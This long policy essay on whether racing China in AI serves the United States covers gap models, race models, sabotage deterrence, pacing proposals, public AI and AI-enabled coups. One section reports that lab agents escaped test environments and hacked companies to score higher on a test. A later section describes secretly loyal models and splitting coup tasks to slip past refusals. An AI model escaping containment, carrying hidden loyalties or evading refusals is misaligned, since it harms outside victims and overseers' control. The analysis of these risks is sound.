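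The main objection, made by Huang, is that controls push China to learn to do without American suppliers. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials in the two countries described the Nvidia chips that trained DeepSeek's R1. Officials in Washington saw a leak that justified tighter controls, while Chinese state media saw proof that the blockade had failed and was forcing Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's programming tools. DeepSeek has since been moving its software to Huawei's chips, so the objection may prove right. For now, a shortage of chips still seems to slow Chinese labs more than the incentive to innovate speeds them up.

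### A simple model of the gap

A small calculation shows why speed and security affect a lead differently. It is only an illustration. Suppose the leader gains *a* points of capability a year. The follower gains *b* points through its own efforts, plus spillover of *k* times the gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Each year the gap therefore changes by:

*a* − *b* − *k* × gap

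While the gap is small, the leader pulls away. As it grows, the follower has more to copy and speeds up, until both advance at the same rate. The gap then stays at (*a* − *b*)/*k*. Dividing the gap by the leader's speed gives a lead of (1 − *b*/*a*)/*k* years.

Let *a* be 15, close to Epoch's measured rate, and let *b* be 5 and *k* be 2. Those last two values are invented.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *k* | Capability lead | Time lead |
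|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 points | 4 months |
| Leader doubles its speed | 30 | 5 | 2 | 12.5 points | 5 months |
| Follower's own progress halves | 15 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.25 points | 5 months |
| Spillover rate halves | 15 | 5 | 1 | 10 points | 8 months |
| Leader slows by a third and spillover rate halves | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 points | 6 months |

Doubling the leader's speed makes its models much better than the follower's but adds only a month to the time lead. With *k* at 2, the time lead cannot exceed six months however fast the leader moves, because the follower copies faster as the leader pulls away. Halving the spillover rate doubles the time lead. Better security and defences against distillation mainly lower *k*. Chip controls mainly lower *b*, and they may also lower *k*, since a lab needs chips to use what it copies. In the last case, the leader is slower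 than at the start, but its time lead is two months longer.

The model also gives some support to fast scaling. Speed more than doubles the capability lead, which may be what matters if a war or a cyberattack depends on whose AI is better that day. To keep its lead, the leader also has to advance faster than the follower would through its own efforts. If *a* fell to 5, the gap would close, and if it fell lower, the follower would take the lead.

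The result also depends on how much of the follower's progress is spillover. If the follower's own progress is more than two-thirds of the leader's speed, doubling the leader's speed adds more months to the lead than halving the spillover rate. We can't tell from the measured gap whether this is the case. A steady gap of 8 points, with both countries gaining 14 points a year, is equally consistent with *b* = 6 and *k* = 1 or with *b* = 10 and *k* = 0.5.

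There is weak evidence that much of the progress at the frontier spills over to Chinese labs. Epoch AI found that frontier progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. If Chinese labs had been relying mostly on their own steady efforts, their lag in months should have grown a lot after that. Epoch's latest estimate of the lag is six to seven months, close to its average since 2023. The evidence is weak because Chinese labs were also investing more and improving their own methods over the same period.

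### What the model leaves out

In the model, speed and spillover are separate, but a lab's business connects them. Labs pay for scaling partly by selling access to their models, and a rival could use any customer account to collect answers for distillation. A lab that kept its best model to itself would give rivals less to copy, but it would also earn less. Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but it also makes the model's answers harder for honest customers to check.

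It also assumes that spillover is smooth, but stolen weights would wipe out most of the time lead at once, and a lab that had scaled faster would lose more. It measures capability with one number, although Kimi K3 shows that a country can be level in one skill and far behind in another.

The most important omission is AI that speeds up its own research. Suppose better models make each country's research faster, so that both gain an extra *r* points a year for every point of capability they already have. The leader has more points, so it gets a bigger boost, and the gap now changes by:

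*a* − *b* + (*r* − *k*) × gap

If *r* is smaller than *k*, the gap still settles, though at a higher level. If *r* is larger, the gap grows without limit, and a small head start could become the permanent advantage that Aschenbrenner expects. Speed would then matter a great deal, but so would security, because a high enough *k* prevents runaway growth. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already accelerate their research. None of the estimates of China's lag shows runaway growth so far. A steady gap is consistent with *r* still being below *k*, but it can't be used to predict when *r* might exceed *k*.

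## Whether racing makes the nation safer

The fourth premise of the race argument is that a country gains more from leading in AI than it loses from the added danger of scaling fast. The main danger is an accident in which a lab in a hurry builds a system it cannot control. A race could also start a war. Either would harm Americans, so even someone who cares only about the United States has to weigh both risks against the benefits of leading.

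### A race with a price on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a capability, *c*, by chance and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage.

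The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, and taking fewer safety precautions helps less.

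The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and suppose neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start with the same *s*, and one thinks about giving up a percentage point of safety:

- Its chance of winning rises by about one point. A win is worth *s*, because the AI works with that probability, and a loss is worth nothing at full enmity. So the gain is *s* points.
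- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to fail. So the cost is half a point.

Each team gains by lowering its safety level, *s*, as long as *s* is above one half, so both end up at one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no chance of disaster.

For *n* teams without information, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

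| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *µ* doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, although extra teams can help when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. To the researchers' surprise, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

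A patriotic stance could raise or lower *e*, the degree to which each lab minds the other winning. Two American labs that mainly want their country to win have less reason to mind which of them wins. But an American lab and a Chinese lab that each consider the other's success a catastrophe are close to *e* = 1.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *e* or *µ*. The model also assumes a single race with a finish line, teams that fear disaster equally, and precautions that always slow a team down. In practice some precautions make up for the delay by attracting customers, who prefer an AI that does what they ask. The model is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a real lab could have an accident while still behind.

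### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts by assuming that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. These assumptions might motivate the United States to race, but the paper argues that a race under them would increase the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

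War is the most direct danger of a race. If China's leaders put survival first and believed that America was months away from making them defenceless, they would have a strong reason to strike before then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

The other two dangers come from the same power that makes AI worth racing for. An AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if its makers could not direct it, and a race gives them less time to learn how. If they could direct it, whoever gave the orders would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Bauschard raises a similar question about Amodei's case for an American lead, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

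Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other did too, and races only because it fears the other won't. This makes cooperation easier, because each side mainly needs a way to check on the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

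Which dilemma a government faces depends largely on how likely it thinks a disaster is. A president who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 1% and expects the winner to dominate the world may prefer to race even if China stops. Katzke and Futerman would first have to persuade that president that the risk is higher, because AI that gives a country a decisive advantage is not necessarily hard to control.

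This argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who expects the winner's advantage to be decisive. It is weaker against Anthropic's view that the competition has no end point, because a rival that can catch up later has less reason to start a war now. But if rivals can catch up later, America also has less reason to hurry.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead might restrain the race. They expect the major powers to reach a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, such as cyberattacks, so if every power knows that its rivals could disable a project that threatened them, none has much reason to start one. The paper presents this as a description of a situation that may soon exist,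 not a call for attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

If they are right, a lab that raced to build superintelligence out of patriotism could make its data centres a target and endanger the people who live near them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence through MAIM as promising, but argues that it would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it, and that threats of sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If labs became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. This complicates American policy, because better security at the labs is one of the best ways to keep rivals from copying their models, but some of the same defences would also make MAIM harder to enforce peacefully.

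### If one country slows alone

Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that a country that slows down alone may face the same danger from a less careful rival, and would also have lost its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause for a similar reason: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that even Amodei's more limited slowdown would help Beijing.

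The race model shows how strong the reply is. In the example with two teams, suppose one returns to complete safety while the other, unaware of this, keeps its safety level at one half. The careful team loses most of its chance of winning, taking only one race in eight, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

The outcome is better if the rival can see what the careful team has done. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but under their assumptions the rival's best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut as many corners to win. The chance of disaster drops to 12%. The careful team wins a third of the time and, by its own values, does better than in the original race. This only works if the rival believes what it sees and fears a disaster too. A government confident in its own labs might take the lead instead.

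People also disagree about how far a real slowdown would set America back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers two kinds. Restricting what labs may use, such as computing power or AI that automates research, would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The other kind makes labs hold back finished models for safety tests. If Chinese labs gain about six months of progress by learning from American models, a six-month delay would also deprive them of six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

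However, withholding models from release does little to prevent accidents inside the labs, because capabilities keep growing there at full speed. It sacrifices less than slowing development would, but it leaves much of the danger in place.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. The estimate from 80,000 Hours is much higher, at 16 times, but nine times is still a large advantage. This advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. Parrack takes three objections seriously: China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it by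 accident.

Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. In Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can always use "get ahead first" to justify going faster, even if they sincerely want to slow down later.

### Agents that left their tests

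Until 2026, much of the argument that people could dangerously lose control of AI relied on systems that did not yet exist. On 21 July that year, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

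Anthropic had similar trouble when its Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Anthropic disclosed another case in September.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks while the company strengthened its test environments and monitoring. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

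Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incidents already show that two leading labs could not reliably keep their agents inside a test.

They are weaker evidence that racing was to blame, since a lab in no hurry can also set up a test badly. The evidence for blaming haste comes more from insiders. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* names two people who left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay. Jacob Coxon warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and Jon Benton accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety.

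### The dispute over pacing

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

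Amodei went further on 12 September, when he argued that labs should slow down now. He gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
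2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 made little sense at the time. The models were too weak to show how an advanced system might deceive people or attack a network, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. Now they have plenty to study. He believes that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spend that time making AI safe.

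According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", promised to bring in evaluators too, and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. Hassabis had already proposed an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, but in the race model, the danger comes from each team doing what is best for itself.

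Trump opposed Amodei's proposed slowdown because he did not want to risk America's lead. China's state-run Global Times was also hostile, calling it an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei does want tighter limits on chip sales to China, which may give America more time but makes it harder to reassure Beijing.

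On 30 November, after a White House accord had recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators, Amodei published a second essay. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model.

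The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A few hours after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

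Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot check the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It also kept releasing new models, including two on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The evaluators could eventually answer much of this objection if Anthropic lets them report on its training schedule.

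Some critics want to slow down much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

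*How to pace the US frontier*, from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, says that independent assessors would ideally enforce a limit on risk, such as 1% existential risk per month. A lab that stayed just under that limit for a year would still run a risk of about 11%, so a limit that sounds strict could permit a lot of danger. The assessors would also have to measure a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

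In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of trying to lead the field so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Amodei calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz points out that it also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

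### Slowing down as a patriotic policy

Patriotism, as Nathanson defined it, requires concern for the country and some sacrifice, but not speed. A lab that had held its agents back until it could control them would have spared two companies in its own country, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which are both based in New York.

Whether a particular slowdown serves the country depends on how much it lowers the chance of a disaster, how much it raises the chance of a Chinese lead, and how bad that lead would be compared with the disaster. Suppose a delay would lower the chance of a disaster by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 5. The delay is then worthwhile if a Chinese lead would be less than three-fifths as bad for Americans as the disaster. A Chinese lead might well be worse than a few weeks of broken networks, but almost nothing would be worse than a permanent loss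 of control. Much of the disagreement between Trump and Lifland is about these three quantities, and patriotism doesn't settle any of them.

The country would also lose some of the benefits of better AI for a while. That loss may be small at first, because companies are adopting AI slowly, and The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that a slowdown would give them time to catch up. If Ding is right about diffusion, a year spent using existing models more widely could even make the country stronger. The loss would be greater in medicine, where Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, because a delay could come too late for patients who are dying now.

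Slowing one lab affects the country differently from slowing all of them. If Anthropic delays its next model while OpenAI carries on, America's lead depends on OpenAI and may not shrink at all. The delay does the nation little harm, but it does not reduce the risk of an accident at OpenAI. A law that slows every American lab would reduce more of the danger and put more of the lead at risk. So someone worried about China can reasonably oppose the law without thinking that Anthropic's delay is bad for the country.

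A lab may also have selfish reasons to want everyone to slow down. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he notes that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A general slowdown could help the leading companies keep their positions, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. The proposal may still be right, but Anthropic's interest in it is a good reason to let Congress or a regulator decide how long labs must wait, and to have someone other than Anthropic check that they do.

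## Private power over a strategic technology

Amodei and Altman can speed up or slow down a technology that the armed forces already use, and no voter elected either of them. Critics of this arrangement tend to run together three worries:

- Defiance: a firm can overrule an elected government by refusing it something, or by withdrawing something it relies on.
- Dependence: the state comes to rely on a few firms, which can then charge more, deliver less or put their other interests first.
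- Takeover: the people who run the firm and the people who run the state use AI to escape the voters, courts and legislators who are supposed to restrain them.

These worries need separate answers. Even if a supplier never refuses an order, the army may be unable to replace it, and the order may come from a president who means to stay in office illegally.

### Technical skill and political authority

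Sankar thinks the builders of AI mistake technical skill for political wisdom. He borrows "jagged intelligence", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for AI that is clever at some things and stupid at others, and says technologists are more jagged than most people. In his view, they assume that building a technology qualifies them to decide how society uses it, and they try to protect democracy by micromanaging access to their models.

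People don't learn whether a war is just by training a frontier model. But Sankar is also a technologist with firm political opinions. A photograph in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* shows the Army's chief of staff swearing Sankar and three other technology executives into a corps meant to modernise the military.

His charge is stronger as a point about authority. An engineer may have better judgement than the president but has no mandate from voters. The kind of limit a lab sets therefore matters. A lab that keeps its model out of autonomous weapons because the model makes too many mistakes is making a technical judgement, and it probably knows the model better than the Pentagon does. But if it refuses to help with a lawful programme because it disapproves of it, it is making a political choice. Sellers make such choices all the time,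 but a government with no other supplier has to accept the lab's decision.

Labs that work willingly with the military also keep some of this power. Early in 2026, a software developer asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Mulligan said no, because "We control which models we deploy". Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* relays the exchange, which The New Stack reported.

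### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the usual example of a firm overruling a government. Ukrainian forces came to depend on it after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, asked in 2024 whether one person or firm should be able to undermine American policy in a major conflict. They cited a *New York Times* report that Musk had withheld service to thwart a Ukrainian attack.

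The facts of this example are less clear than they first appear. In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and the drones lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage there. Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been on. He said he had refused an urgent request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account.

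Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asks how this undermined American policy, since Musk was not an agent of the government. The request came from Ukraine. Musk has said that American sanctions kept him from serving Crimea without official approval. He has also said that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden, but no public evidence shows that Biden gave one.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious episode. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, Kherson is a much better example of private power than Crimea, because troops had planned around a service they already had and could not replace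 it in the middle of a battle.

The Crimean case shows a firm declining to extend its help to an ally, and the Kherson case, if true, shows a firm withdrawing help it was already giving. A buyer can guard against withdrawal with a contract, and the Pentagon signed one for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023. A refusal is harder to prevent, and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic began with one.

### The case against national champions

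Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal, a former White House official, wrote mainly about dependence. They think that unregulated national champions are themselves a risk to national security. They were answering the claim that America needs its biggest technology companies to beat China and should not restrain them with regulation or antitrust cases. Zuckerberg had argued that breaking up the American giants would let Chinese ones dominate. Sitaraman and Pascal give three reasons for their view.

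The first is lock-in, where an agency builds its systems around one supplier, trains its staff on them and then finds it too expensive to leave. The supplier can then raise its prices or demand concessions. The NSA was in something like this position with Mythos after the government banned Anthropic's products.

Weak competition also makes suppliers worse. Traditional defence contractors often deliver late and over budget, and the Pentagon keeps hiring them because it has few alternatives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces this to a 1993 Pentagon dinner, known in the industry as the Last Supper, where Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry warned executives to expect deep and lasting cuts. Within two decades, mergers had reduced more than 75 firms to five, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations. Sankar criticizes the same mergers, but he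 concludes that the Pentagon needs speed and deregulation.

Finally, the companies' interests may differ from the country's. Most of the largest technology firms sell in China, make hardware there or have tried to enter its market. Sitaraman and Pascal expect firms to favour their shareholders when these interests conflict, as critics accused Nvidia of doing with its chip sales, though they don't accuse executives of bad intentions.

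Their remedy, which they call public AI, has two parts. The government would build its own data centres, organise public data, develop models and hire the people to do it. It would also regulate private AI companies somewhat as it has regulated railways and telephone networks:

- Structural separation would stop a company from owning both essential infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning the coal they carried, since a railway could otherwise overcharge rival mines.
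- Non-discrimination rules would make chip makers, cloud providers and labs serve all customers on the same terms.
- Ownership rules would limit foreign control.

A strict structural separation rule would break up Google, one of America's leading labs, because it designs chips, rents out computing power and trains frontier models. A non-discrimination rule would stop a lab from turning the army away while serving everyone else, but the lab could still refuse to let the army use its models for mass surveillance if it banned that use for every customer.

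Defenders of big companies often point out that Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was heavily regulated, so the example supports their case for regulation. It shows that a large company can innovate under regulation, but one company is weak evidence about what would suit AI.

### Cost, talent and speed

Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure and has experience of government supercomputing, mainly objects that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" Sitaraman and Pascal expect does not exist in AI. A government that trained good engineers would lose them to companies unless it offered competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that suited the best of them.

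Cost is just as serious a problem. Most of the money in AI goes on data centres and training models, so a complete public system would have to duplicate what the companies have built. The budget request that Sitaraman and Pascal cite sought $455 million for the Department of Energy's AI initiative, and even that programme seemed likely to use some private infrastructure. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together plan capital spending of roughly 1,600 times that amount in 2026.

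Lockwood also doubts that a government could keep up with an industry in which six months is a long time. He thinks Sitaraman and Pascal are wrong about competition, at least among labs, where people work 60-hour weeks because the rivalry is so fierce. Chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated, and he says less about those.

Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated some of this. They want public AI to exist alongside the private industry, and they cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Covid vaccines as proof that the government can move quickly. But private firms did much of the work in those projects. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, and Grumman built the lunar lander. These examples better fit the model Lockwood prefers, in which the government sets the goal, pays for the work and owns the result, while contractors build and run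 it. The Department of Energy's supercomputing laboratories already work this way.

Lockwood doubted in 2024 that a successful company would ever withhold a critical product from the government over a political difference, reasoning that companies outlast presidencies. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms two years later is at least a partial counterexample.

A public frontier lab therefore looks unrealistic at anything near current budgets, but the government could get some of the same independence for much less. It could employ enough specialists to test what it buys. It could also insist on a licensed copy of a model's weights to run on government machines, so that the model stays available during a dispute with the supplier. The copy would go out of date, but an agency that can manage for six months on an older model has time to find another supplier.

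### Nationalisation by degrees

Others want the state to own all or part of the companies. In mid-2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), the government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought bad for citizens. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that a public fund would hold the shares. Sanders compared the fund to Norway's oil fund, which helps pay for public services, and Alaska's, which pays residents $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

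Sanders also makes a moral-debt argument, saying that AI is built on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, so the wealth it creates must benefit humanity. Reason, a libertarian magazine, answers that "influence does not create ownership". Even if it did, many of the people who produced that material are not American, and an American fund would not pay them.

Trump was open to companies voluntarily giving the government shares, saying that this "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, relays a NOTUS report that officials had held early talks about this with Altman and others. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions a reported 5% stake in OpenAI and thinks nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, purchasing, export controls and vetoes. He favours small non-voting stakes,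 whose returns could pay for worker retraining or public computing power.

The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. A non-voting 5% stake would bring the government money but leave the board free to defy it. The "golden share" that the Trump administration obtained in U.S. Steel gives Washington unusual power over the company's operations without a large claim on its profits. Neither kind of share creates another supplier, so the state would remain as dependent on the company as before.

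Public ownership could also strengthen the pressure to scale, because a state that owns shares has a financial reason to want their price to rise. Dolan reports that the government's 10% stake in Intel was worth about $10 billion when acquired in August 2025 and $50 billion by the following summer. Trump told Fortune that he should have asked for more. If the government owned half of OpenAI, it would lose money whenever it slowed the company down, and so would any household that relied on a yearly cheque.

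Some people support full nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Altman has said it might be better for the government to build AGI, although he thinks that unlikely on the present course. Karp predicted in cruder terms that the state would nationalise the technology if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. From him, this sounds more like a warning to other companies than a proposal.

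R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always for the same reasons. That history justifies some suspicion of such calls. But the United States put nuclear weapons under public ownership in 1946, and few people now want private companies to own them. The harder problem for Ackerman is that a state-owned AI company would answer to whoever was president.

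### When a ruler needs fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that nobody seizes a country alone. A ruler needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and enough other people to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it said that citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had made the vote possible.

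If AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group might exploit this:

- Open loyalty: a head of state orders military and government AI that obeys him personally, and uses it to replace people who might refuse.
- Secret loyalty: somebody inside a lab, such as its chief executive, trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its customers. If AI does most of the work of building later models, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to the armies that buy them.
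- Exclusive access: a few people keep the most capable model for themselves and use many copies of it to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else can match.

A president and a lab could also combine their powers. The president commands the army and can keep a project secret by law, while the lab controls the model and knows how to alter it.

Most of this is still speculative. No army has enough robots to occupy a capital, and a coup today would need many armed people. But AI already reduces the number of people involved in some military work, as the Georgetown study of Maven found for targeting. This saves a lot of labour but leaves far fewer people who might notice an unlawful order and object.

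AI firms' ties to the state are also growing in more ordinary ways. The Bulletin examined nine AI firms that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that did. From 2022 to 2024, the firms and their employees increased their campaign contributions to members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. The firms' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. This spending is lawful, the largest weapons makers spend far more, and it is hardly evidence of a planned coup. But it means the firms are spending more to influence Congress, which is supposed to supervise both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

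Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Independent teams would test whether the models refuse and search the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Security would have to stop even senior executives from using a version without safeguards. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. The three also advise against merging the labs into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

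These checks have weaknesses. A planner can divide a coup into harmless-looking tasks, such as writing a troop schedule or listing telephone exchanges. Legality can also be hard for a model to judge. Yoon, for example, claimed the constitution allowed what he did. A model that refused too readily could fail an army in a real emergency. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want several independent parties to have access to the most powerful models, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

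### Obedience and refusal

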